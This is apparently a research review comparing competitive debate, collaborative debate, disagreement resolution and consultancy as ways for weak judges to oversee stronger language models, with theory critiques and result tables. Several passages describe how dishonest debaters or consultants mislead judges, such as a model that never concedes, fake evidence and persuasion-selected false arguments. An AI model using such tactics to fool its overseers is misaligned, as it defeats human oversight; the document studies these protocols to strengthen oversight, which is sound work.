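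- *Collaboration:* the error rate after a collaborative debate is at most R₀, and it is lower if the messages contain any information about the right answer that would change a verdict.

The third condition is slightly stricter here than in the paper, which requires only that the messages carry some information. An informative message can lower an ideal judge's confidence from 90% to 80% without changing its choice, which leaves the error rate the same.

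Chen and colleagues combine the propositions to rank the protocols by error rate, V: V(collaboration) ≤ V(consensus) ≤ R₀ = V(competition).

### How much the ranking proves

The ranking depends on Chen and colleagues' choice to score competition at its worst equilibrium and the other two protocols at their best. Consensus-seeking also has an uninformative equilibrium. If A and B answer 6 March regardless of the evidence, they always agree, so both earn the highest possible payoff and the judge learns nothing. Consensus-seeking at its worst therefore does no better than competition, and competition at its best can lower the error rate below R₀. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes the worst case and is compatible with experiments in which debate helped.

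The step from consensus to collaboration has a different weakness. The proof compares a full exchange with a shortened version of the same exchange. But models working toward agreement will write different messages from models looking for errors, so the proof doesn't compare the two protocols.

An ideal judge also can't do worse than R₀, so the first proposition does not explain how competition could make a judge less accurate. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that confident falsehoods can mislead real judges. That is plausible, but their theorems don't cover such judges. A real judge might also do worse with a longer and more honest transcript that it can't follow.

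Collaborative debaters have a reason to avoid babbling, since uninformative messages get no reward. However, Chen and colleagues assume this reward scheme and suggest that future work could train debaters on it. Such training would require questions with an answer key, and a judge would then have to hope that the models behaved the same way on questions without one.

Even this payoff would not quite reward honesty. In information theory, a message is informative if it narrows down the answer for a reader who knows how the sender behaves. If a model always names the wrong one of two dates, an ideal judge would choose the other, so the model is as informative as one that always names the right date. A judge who believed the model would be wrong every time. The payoff does not discourage this behaviour, although the collaborative prompt's requests for verified quotations and self-audits may.

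### When the judge can check some claims

The babbling argument fails if the judge can check the right claim. Suppose the tribunal judge has a legal dictionary. A, who has the right answer, can tell the judge to look up "clear days", and competition gives A a reason to do so because B has no equally good reply. Similarly, the prime-counting debate works because the judge can test the last number.

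Checks can also protect a judge when there is no opposing model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers a person who reviews a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The person checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records and rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails. This limits the probability of accepting a bad schedule, whatever the model says to defend it.

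Random checks can take a lot of work, though. If a schedule violates one of its 1,000 requirements, the reviewer needs to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the violation. Each check also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a good schedule. If the reviewer wrongly fails one check in a thousand, a perfect schedule has only about a 39% chance of passing all 950. An opponent who has found the violation can point the reviewer to it, which reduces the work to a single check.

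An honest and careful collaborative partner would point out the same conflict. In a competition, the opponent gains by pointing it out, so the judge doesn't have to rely on its goodwill. The theory therefore favours competition when the honest debater can find the decisive claim and the judge can check it. In the prime-factor example the honest debater can't find that claim, and in the tribunal dispute without a dictionary the judge can't check it.

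### When agreement beats debate

If the judge can't check the decisive claim, it may do better to let the models settle the dispute themselves. Jiang and colleagues analyse when this approach, disagreement resolution, works better. They first prove that a judge can't, in general, count on benefiting from consultation unless at least one consultant is more capable than the judge. They then examine how the judge's accuracy depends on how the exchange ends.

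They assume that the judge almost always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree. If the consultants remain divided, the judge almost always picks one of their two answers, and it picks the right one with probability q. This hit rate is one half for a judge with no relevant ability and doesn't fall as the judge becomes more capable. Leaving out the rare exceptions, the accuracy of disagreement resolution is

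P(truth consensus) + q × P(consultants still divided).

When the consultants agree on a wrong answer, the judge accepts it, so these agreement traps add nothing to accuracy. In competitive debate the consultants always disagree, so accuracy is q, the probability that the judge picks the right answer when they disagree.

The break-even point follows in a few lines. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the consultants reach agreement, and let *t* be the share of those agreements that are true. Then

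- accuracy with disagreement resolution = at + (1 − a)q
- accuracy with competitive debate = q
- difference = a(t − q)

So disagreement resolution does better if the consultants' agreements are true more often than the judge picks the right side in a debate (*t* > *q*). How often the consultants agree affects the size of the difference but not which protocol does better.

If the consultants agree on 90 of 100 contested questions, and 63 of those agreements are true, then *t* is 70%. The table shows how many questions each of two different judges gets right in this case.

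| | Judge who guesses (q = 50%) | Stronger judge (q = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| True agreements accepted | 63 | 63 |
| Right on the 10 remaining disputes | 5 | 8 |
| Total with disagreement resolution | 68 | 71 |
| Total with competitive debate | 50 | 80 |

The consultants are the same in both columns, but disagreement resolution gets 18 more questions right than debate with the first judge and nine fewer with the second. Switching to the stronger judge adds 30 correct answers under debate but only three under disagreement resolution, where the judge decides only ten disputes. Jiang and colleagues prove that this low sensitivity to the judge holds in general. It helps when the judge is weak, but it also means the protocol benefits little from a good judge.

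This calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at the disputes that remain after the discussion, but these may well be harder than average. If the judge's hit rate on them is 20 percentage points lower than in an ordinary debate, and the consultants agree on 90% of the questions, *t* has to exceed *q* by about two percentage points. The correction is larger if the consultants agree less often.

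Beating a guessing judge also doesn't require much truth-seeking. On the contested GPQA questions, GPT-4o could have accepted Claude's answer every time without reading its reasoning. The agreements would then have been true 60.3% of the time, which was Claude's initial accuracy and is enough to beat a guessing judge. The discussion has helped only if *t* is above 60.3%.

### Does good calibration make agreements true?

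Jiang and colleagues argue that *t* will be high if the consultants are well *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. They measure calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A lower score is better. According to their Lemma 4, a consultant with a Brier score of β holds a wrong answer at most 4β of the time, so two such consultants would both be right with probability at least 1 − 8β.

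As printed, the lemma is false. It defines the stated probability as the consultant's confidence in the correct answer, and the outcome as 1 if the consultant chooses that answer. Suppose the deadline is 5 March, but B is certain that it is 6 March. B's confidence in 5 March is 0, and the outcome is also 0 because B doesn't choose 5 March. B therefore receives a perfect score of 0, and the lemma implies that B is never wrong. The proof in the appendix actually limits how often a consultant's choice conflicts with its own belief, which doesn't rule out B's error because B chooses the answer it believes.

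The lemma becomes true if the probability is the consultant's confidence in its chosen answer and this confidence is never below one half. Each wrong choice then scores at least 0.5², or 0.25, so if the average score is β, the share of wrong choices is at most 4β. This reading also fits the experiments, where the prompt restated the consultants' current answer and then asked how certain they were.

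But a low Brier score is then a much stronger condition than good calibration. A consultant that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, and the lemma guarantees only that it is wrong at most 96% of the time. For the bound to guarantee that both consultants are right more than half the time, β must be below 0.0625. A perfectly calibrated consultant with constant confidence meets this condition only if it is right more than 93% of the time. The theorem's assumption is therefore close to its conclusion, since consultants that are almost always right will mostly agree on right answers.

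The reported scores cannot meet this condition. Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence into probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the best possible score is 0.0625, for a consultant that is always right and always highly confident. Even with that score, the bound would guarantee a truth consensus only half the time, which a judge could match by guessing.

Jiang and colleagues also report that the consultants scored well on moves that ended in the right answer (0.068 to 0.135, where lower is better) and badly on moves that ended in a wrong one (0.411 to 0.549). They take this as evidence that better calibration leads to truth consensus. However, a model that reported high confidence on every move would score 0.0625 in the first group and 0.5625 in the second. The consultant GLM-4.6 came close to this, with about 0.07 and 0.54, so its stated confidence was almost useless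 as a sign of whether it was right. Claude Sonnet 4 was somewhat less confident when it was wrong.

The break-even condition holds without the lemma, but researchers have to measure *t* and *q* for each pair of consultants and each judge. Both values also depend on whether the consultants are honest. Suppose B's only aim is to get 6 March accepted, so it never concedes. Every agreement with A is then an agreement trap, and *t* is zero. The judge can be right only when A doesn't give way, so disagreement resolution does worse than debate whenever A sometimes gives way and the judge sometimes picks the right side. Under Jiang and colleagues' formula, disagreement resolution is therefore more vulnerable to dishonest models than debate is, because B can persuade A to abandon the right answer before the judge decides. Jiang and colleagues themselves consider the two protocols similarly vulnerable.

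## Which did better when the two were tested head to head?

Two studies have tested competitive debate and a collaborative protocol on the same questions, and collaboration scored higher in both. Jiang and colleagues compared competitive debate with disagreement resolution, using judges much weaker than the consultants. Their result is fairly solid for weak judges, although debate did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues compared competitive debate with collaborative debate in a test of error detection, where the judge was the same model as one of the debaters. Their result depends heavily on how they scored the test.

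### Disagreement resolution against debate

Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They took multiple-choice questions from GPQA, from SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate disciplines) and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on more than 100 subjects. They kept only those that exactly one consultant in the pair got right, which left 367 questions for the first pair and 253 for the second. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

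The table gives accuracy in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for GPT-4o-mini as judge and the second for Gemma.

| Consultants and questions | Stronger consultant alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude, GPQA | 60.3 | 60.9 / 52.2 | 63.9 / 50.0 | 67.5 / 65.9 |
| GPT-4o and Claude, SuperGPQA | 69.3 | 66.7 / 61.4 | 68.3 / 52.0 | 64.7 / 64.7 |
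| GPT-4o and Claude, Humanity's Last Exam | 63.6 | 58.0 / 56.8 | 34.7 / 44.3 | 38.6 / 37.5 |
| GLM and Kimi, GPQA | 65.4 | 66.7 / 45.2 | 69.2 / 46.8 | 77.2 / 74.3 |
| GLM and Kimi, SuperGPQA | 68.1 | 52.8 / 56.9 | 41.7 / 46.2 | 66.2 / 66.7 |
| GLM and Kimi, Humanity's Last Exam | 61.2 | 51.2 / 55.0 | 32.6 / 41.3 | 58.8 / 62.5 |
| Overall average | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%. The gap was 4.3 points when the consultants were GPT-4o and Claude, and 21.3 points when they were GLM and Kimi. Disagreement resolution led in 10 of the 12 conditions, and in eight of them, including all six with GLM and Kimi, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Debate led with GPT-4o-mini on SuperGPQA and with Gemma on Humanity's Last Exam, both times with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, but neither lead was statistically clear.

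Comparing either protocol with the judges' average of 19.6% on their own overstates the improvement, because a judge alone has to choose among all the options. A judge who hears two consultants can narrow the choice to two answers, one of which is right. Flipping a coin between them would score 50%, and the debates did no better than that on average. With GLM and Kimi as consultants on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini was right after 32.6% of debates, but it would have scored 38.8% by always siding with GLM, the weaker consultant.

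Debate also did worse than double consultancy, with 49.2% against 57.0% overall and a lower score in eight of the 12 conditions. These judges did better with two unconnected explanations than with two models attacking each other's explanations. Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy in nine conditions, but for GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy had the highest average of the three, with 59.3% against 56.5% for disagreement resolution and 52.2% for debate.

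That deficit comes from Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long exchanges on very complex questions may overload the judge. Overload could explain the poor debate scores, but it doesn't fit disagreement resolution, where the consultants nearly always ended up agreeing and the judge nearly always accepted their answer. Claude started with the right answer on 63.6% of these questions, but the judge chose the right answer on about 38%. The consultants must have abandoned many right answers during their discussion, before the judge read anything.

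### Should the judge have trusted the stronger consultant?

A judge who always followed Claude in the first pair and Kimi in the second would have scored 64.6%, higher than any protocol's average. In each pair, the same consultant was stronger on all three sets of questions, so the judge could probably have identified it from its general record. If only accuracy on these questions mattered, following that consultant would have been better than using a protocol.

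On GPQA, disagreement resolution beat the stronger consultant by 6 to 12 points with both pairs and both judges. Elsewhere it fell short in seven of eight conditions.

A judge who always follows the stronger consultant never catches that consultant's mistakes. To test whether disagreement resolution does more than pass on the better model's answer, Jiang and colleagues randomly discarded questions until each consultant was right about half the time. Always following one consultant would then score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% across the 12 conditions, and debate averaged about 42%. So disagreement resolution did favor true answers, and the gap between the protocols wasn't just due to one consultant being stronger.

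The benefit was uneven, though. Disagreement resolution scored 66% to 77% on the balanced GPQA questions and 60% to 67% on SuperGPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 49% to 52% with GLM and Kimi but only 34% to 36% with GPT-4o and Claude. One possible reason is that a consultant can recognize a correct argument on a moderately hard question but not on the hardest ones. If so, the protocol would be least useful on the questions where a judge most needs help.

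Jiang and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive consultants would change the result. One consultant wrote two or four versions of each message, and the other picked the most convincing one after being told to ignore whether it was true. On the 126 GPQA questions for GPT-4o and Claude, the judge answered 84 to 90 correctly, compared with 85 when the consultants wrote only one version. Selecting for persuasion did little harm, at least with models that weren't trying to deceive each other.

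### The result reverses with stronger judges

For GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three judges on each benchmark by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. The break-even condition in the previous section predicts a reversal of this kind.

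The evidence for where the reversal occurs is weak. Gemma ranked above GPT-4o-mini on GPQA by only two questions, with 33 of 126 correct against 31, and ranked below it on SuperGPQA. The comparison also covers only one pair of consultants, because the judges differed too little on the other pair's questions. We can't tell from these results whether a given judge is strong enough for debate.

### Collaborative debate in error detection

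Chen and colleagues used ReaLMistake, a benchmark of responses by older language models in which people have marked the mistakes. Their main experiments used 420 responses by GPT-4, split equally among three tasks: writing a math problem that met a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question could be answered. The judge had to decide whether each response contained a mistake, and about 62% did.

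The table shows F2 scores averaged over ten runs with different random seeds. F2 penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Debaters | Better single model | Collaborative debate | Consensus-seeking discussion | Competitive debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
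| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), put the advantage at 19%. Collaborative debate's lead over consensus-seeking discussion was much smaller, between 0.6 and 2.6 points.

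Competitive debate scored so badly that comparing collaborative debate with one model working alone is a harder test. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama debated each other, collaborative debate scored 2.6 or 2.1 points higher than the better of the two alone, depending on which of them judged. With the weaker Mistral Small as the partner, it scored 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone but 2.5 points above Llama alone. In a separate single run that included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, pairing it with GPT-4o-mini brought no gain (82.1 against 82.2 for GPT-4o-mini), while pairing it with Llama added three points.

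A debate uses far more computation than a single answer, which alone could explain some of the gain. Chen and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini and Llama each answer the same question repeatedly and taking each model's most common verdict. At about 14,700 tokens per response, enough for one model to answer 14 times, collaborative debate still scored higher. It also beat a vote that pooled repeated answers from both models, which levelled off at an F2 of about 82 after 28 answers.

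The gain seems to come from combining models that make different mistakes. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated collaboratively and a third judged, they averaged 80.9, slightly less than the 82.2 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. Removing the more elaborate parts of the debaters' instructions (the quotation checks, stated confidence and self-audit) together made little difference, lowering the average for Llama and GPT-4o-mini from 86.2 to 85.6.

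### A high F2 from flagging almost everything

These F2 scores have a serious problem because a judge who calls every response wrong would score about 89, higher than the average of any model or protocol that Chen and colleagues tested on these responses. About 62% of the responses contain a mistake, so this judge would catch every error and about 62% of its flags would be correct.

The table shows how many responses each judge flagged, worked out from the scores reported for the single run. It covers the 140 math problems, of which 87 contained a mistake and 53 didn't, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge. The last column is the share of errors caught minus the share of correct responses wrongly flagged. It is zero for a judge that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses.

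| | Errors caught (of 87) | Correct responses flagged (of 53) | F2 | Accuracy | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 | 67% | 15 points |
| Collaborative debate | 87 | 48 | 90.1 | 66% | 9 points |
| Competitive debate | 56 | 28 | 64.8 | 58% | 12 points |
| Flag every response | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 62% | 0 points |

The judge flagged 135 of the 140 responses after collaborative debate and 84 after competitive debate. Flagging fewer responses lowered its F2 by 25 points. But the judge was slightly better at telling wrong responses from correct ones after competitive debate, according to the measure in the last column.

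Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, used this measure, known as Youden's J, after a commenter objected that F1 scores can favor one judge over another even when both are guessing. By this measure, competitive debate did modestly better on both the math and answerability tasks for three of the six pairs in the single run, including both pairings of GPT-4o-mini and Llama. Collaborative debate did better on both tasks for the other three, including both pairs with DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the answerability task, collaborative debate led by 27 points. After competitive debate, the judge for that pair flagged only 20 of 140 responses, and half of those flags were wrong.

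So competitive debate made these judges much less likely to report a mistake, and the F2 score penalizes missed mistakes heavily. This matters if false alarms do little harm and the judge's job is to catch mistakes. But it doesn't show that judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones after collaborative debate, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Collaborative debate's extra flagging sometimes caught real errors. On the answerability task, GPT-4o-mini caught 68 of 87 errors alone and 78 after a collaborative debate with Llama, though it also raised three more false alarms after the debate.

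### What the debaters wrote

Chen and colleagues also rated the transcripts for overconfidence, fake evidence and repetition. Competitive debaters often made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed", and presented fake evidence, a label the researchers also apply to misreading the task's requirements. Models in consensus-seeking discussions mostly repeated each other, sometimes almost word for word. All three problems were less common in collaborative debates, although some overconfidence remained.

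Competitive debaters who have to defend a false verdict can be expected to make false claims. A fairer test uses only responses on which the two models initially disagreed, because one side is then wrong under either protocol. An independent rater judged individual claims from the debates on these responses. Collaborative debates had the largest share of supported claims, and competitive debates had the largest share of contradicted ones. Collaborative debaters also made the most claims that were both supported and sufficient to settle the verdict. This is better evidence for collaboration than the F2 scores, since a judge can't improve the quality of the arguments by flagging more responses.

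It is less clear whether the debaters found the right mistakes. For the math problems, Chen and colleagues checked how often Llama and DeepSeek-R1 identified the same kind of error as the human annotators. Collaborative debate did at least as well as competitive debate in all five categories. It did better than DeepSeek-R1 alone in two categories and equally well in the other three. It identified 44% of number-format errors, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-R1 alone, and 29% of the cases of missing content, compared with 14%.

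### The missing weak judge

Chen and colleagues' main experiments don't show whether collaborative debate helps a judge supervise models stronger than itself, because the judge was the same model as the first debater. When they swapped one judge for another, the average F2 changed by 0.03 after collaborative debate and by 22.88 after competitive debate. They conclude that any competent judge can evaluate a collaborative transcript.

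The protocol itself explains part of that stability. In collaborative debate, the judge rules only when the models' first verdicts differ, which happened on 25% to 40% of the responses, depending on the pair. The competitive judge ruled on every response, so it had many more chances to affect the result.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing a weak judge when they had Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, judge a debate between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. Compared with GPT-4o-mini as judge, average F2 fell from 80.9 to 74.4 for collaborative debate and from 61.2 to 53.2 for competitive debate, so collaborative debate kept its lead. They give no score for Mistral-7B working alone on these responses, so we can't tell whether either protocol helped it.

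### How fair were the debate baselines?

Neither study compared collaboration with debate at its best, because the competitive debaters in both had to defend fixed sides. This can make debate look weaker than it is, and Elasky and colleagues note the same problem with consultancy.

Jiang and colleagues reduced this problem by letting each debater defend its own first answer, but the debater couldn't change that answer later. In the puzzle about making 24, GPT-4o wrote in the fourth round that Claude's solution was valid, then kept arguing for its own on the grounds that its own avoided fractions. In disagreement resolution, it could have switched. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from looking for a crux and how much from permission to concede. A third condition, in which the consultants may change their answers but get no instructions about listing conflicts, would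 have separated the two.

Chen and colleagues used a version of competitive debate, adapted mainly from Kenton and colleagues, that had a bigger handicap. It required a debate on every response, even when both models had already reached the same verdict, so one of them had to argue against their shared verdict. On most pairs, this would happen in well over half of the debates. Forced disagreement may also explain a strange result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that two small models solved about 90% of the time on their own. With competitive debate, accuracy fell from 88.4% on a budget of four model calls to 47.4% on a budget of eight.

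Chen and colleagues tested a fairer version for error detection, in which the competitive debaters also skipped the debate when they agreed. Competitive debate's scores rose but stayed below those of collaborative debate on every pair. Competitive debate also scored lower when the collaborative debaters had to debate every response. The unnecessary debates therefore account for only part of the gap in F2.

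The debaters in both studies were also untrained. Jiang and colleagues used the first draft of every argument. They credit earlier successes of debate to making debaters more persuasive, but they tried selecting for persuasiveness only in disagreement resolution. Training could change the results more than selection. Kenton and colleagues warned that their own experiments with untrained debaters gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method, and the same applies to both comparisons here. Nobody knows whether training would preserve the cooperative behavior either.

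Length is a less serious concern. The debaters in the first study and the collaborative debaters in the second had word limits. With Llama and GPT-4o-mini, collaborative transcripts used about 15% more tokens than competitive ones, which is too little to explain the differences.

Failed runs don't explain them either. In one of Jiang and colleagues' conditions, six of 72 debates broke off and were excluded from the results. Even if the judge had been right on all six, debate would have scored about 47% there, compared with 66% for disagreement resolution.

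### Other comparisons and newer models

Nobody seems to have independently replicated either study yet. The closest evidence comes from *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-agent debate on text and images, which found that collaborative methods consistently outperformed adversarial ones. One of its main collaborative methods is LLM Debate, the consensus-seeking procedure by Du and colleagues. The benchmark measures whether a group of models answers correctly and doesn't appear to include a weak judge. It therefore supports the idea that models reason better together when they aren't competing, but provides little evidence about oversight.

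Elasky and colleagues do use weak judges, and they call their proposer-critic protocol collaborative because the critic may agree with the proposer. They compared it with consultancy but not with an adversarial version. When a commenter objected to this, they replied that they wanted to train models on both kinds of game.

The models in these studies are also no longer among the most capable. Jiang and colleagues chose consultants that still made many mistakes on GPQA. More capable consultants would probably disagree on fewer of its questions, and the remaining disagreements would probably be on the hardest ones. For such consultants, the results on Humanity's Last Exam may be a better guide than those on GPQA. On that exam, disagreement resolution worked much better for GLM and Kimi than for GPT-4o and Claude, and a new pair of consultants could resemble either pair.

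## When does adversarial debate help a weak judge?

The weak judges in the previous section did no better than chance after a competitive debate, but other experiments have found clear gains. Much of the difference comes from why the judge cannot verify the answer. Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote evidence that the judge could not otherwise see. When judges saw the whole problem but reasoned less well than the debaters, some became more accurate, many hardly changed and a few got worse.

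### Debates about a hidden text

The first experiments of this kind used people as debaters. Kenton and colleagues report that debates of one or two turns in 2022 did not make judges significantly more accurate. In a 2023 experiment, debate made judges more accurate with strong human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between models helped a judge answer hard questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, read the story and defended opposing answers for three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For every argument, the researchers generated 16 versions and had a model pick the most persuasive one.

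| Accuracy in percent | People as judges | Models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

Comparing debate with consultancy is more informative than comparing it with the judge alone, although the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap.

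Training would reward debaters for convincing the judge, which might make them better at deceiving it. To get an early indication, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness from four models and ranked them by how often they won. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

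In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection improved the arguments for wrong answers more than the arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers, which left more room for improvement on false ones. A debater can answer a false argument by quoting the passage that refutes it, whereas a judge facing a lone consultant has to draw that passage out with questions. Failing to do so was the most common error in consultancy.

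The human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. When they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A supervisor could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers.

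All of this depended on the verified quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which its answer was right. Even with them, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it chose poor quotations.

Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern on three reading tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than it was alone. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. Debate is therefore useful when the judge can't read the text.

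### When the judge sees the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks with no hidden text, including math, logic and science questions. Debate again beat consultancy with randomly assigned answers. Compared with the judge answering alone, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did better alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate, by a margin that was statistically significant but not by much (p = 0.037).
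- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

They suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. If so, debate helps judges that are weaker than the debaters but able to follow their arguments. The idea is plausible, but only one of these four judges benefited, so it remains a hypothesis. Developers train and select models on answering questions directly, so another possibility is that the judges had too little practice weighing two opposing cases. Training a model to judge debates would test this explanation.

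More persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts on the reading tasks, as in the experiment with science fiction stories. The other tasks showed no clear trend, perhaps because the judges relied less on what the debaters told them.

Kenton and colleagues' most useful comparison for oversight lets the model choose its own answer. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about as convincing when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. In open debate, where an opponent attacked the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones.

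Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the text questions without an article, so each point of accuracy the judge loses on those questions cancels a gain of about five points on the other 16%. In the experiment, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. Debate is still attractive if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it can when the verdict is used as a training reward.

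### A critic who finds the mistake

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found larger gains using proposer-critic debate and a consultant that argued for its own solution. They gave the models 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking rather than summarizing what the other models had written.

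| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
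| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

For the first pair, the gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's performance after consultancy but hardly changed its performance after debate. The gain for the three pairs that benefited was therefore roughly 7 to 16 points. Plain accuracy rose too, by about 8 to 11 points.

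On these three pairs, debate mainly lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, by 7 to 10 points. The share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed about the same. A consultant's explanation made the judge more likely to approve a solution whether or not it was correct. A critic could point to an input on which the program fails, or to an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule. A judge can often work through one such case even if it cannot solve the problem. The theory favors competition in this situation because the dispute comes down to a claim that the judge can check.

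Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the pairs that had gained from debate, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when the researchers removed the later speeches. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect from cutting their debates from three rounds to one. The 2018 theory relies on many rounds to narrow a dispute to something small, but these untrained debaters apparently didn't use the extra rounds that way. In the programming experiments, adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap with debate, so the benefit didn't come simply from using more computation.

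### Two conditions for a useful critic

To explain why two pairs gained nothing, Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge also has to treat the criticism as a claim to check, rather than accept or repeat it.

The first condition fits all five pairs. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, or better by less than a percentage point. The gap in how well the two models solve problems doesn't separate the successes from the failures. Debate helped when the larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, but not when the larger gpt-oss model solved 8.7 points more than its judge.

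There is less evidence for the second condition. The judges in both failed pairs checked less once a critic had spoken, but their critics also had nothing to add, so either problem could explain the failures. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs support a hypothesis, not a general law. All five also matched a debater with a judge from the same model family, and such models may share blind spots.

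The checking rates in the table are also less reassuring than they look, because they cover only correct verdicts and so leave out cases where the judge wrongly trusted a mistaken critic. In a later online account, the researchers reported that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would have scored zero when the critic was wrong, so this judge showed some independence. But the researchers concluded that much of debate's benefit probably came from the critic's better judgment, which the judge mostly approved.

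In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's answer directly would have worked about as well. The judge may still be valuable when the critic has an incentive to mislead, which these critics did not have.

### Is it still debate?

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the procedure had no adversarial version. The commenter thought it was a grader with extra scaffolding, and that research without an adversarial setting only compares ways of organizing helpful models.

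In their reply, Elasky and colleagues described a reward scheme that might make their protocol work in training. The models compete for reward when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a right answer, and are both penalized when they agree on a wrong one. The penalty is meant to discourage lazy agreement, but on questions without an answer key, it would depend on a weak judge noticing a mistake that neither model has mentioned.

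The results are good evidence that an independent critique helps a judge who can check it. They don't show that competition makes the critique honest, since nobody rewarded these models for anything. On the other hand, the proposers were right more often than not, so an opponent required to disagree would have had to attack many correct solutions. The results for weaker judges in the open debates of 2024 suggest that such attacks do harm.

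### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues studied whether debate can correct what a judge already believes. They wrote 100 pairs of claims on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. In one pair, the false claim is that US policy in the 1970s only encouraged exploratory research, and the true claim is that it restricted an existing market. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably believe the false claim. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three short turns, without access to any hidden text. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with the wrong belief about the general topic.

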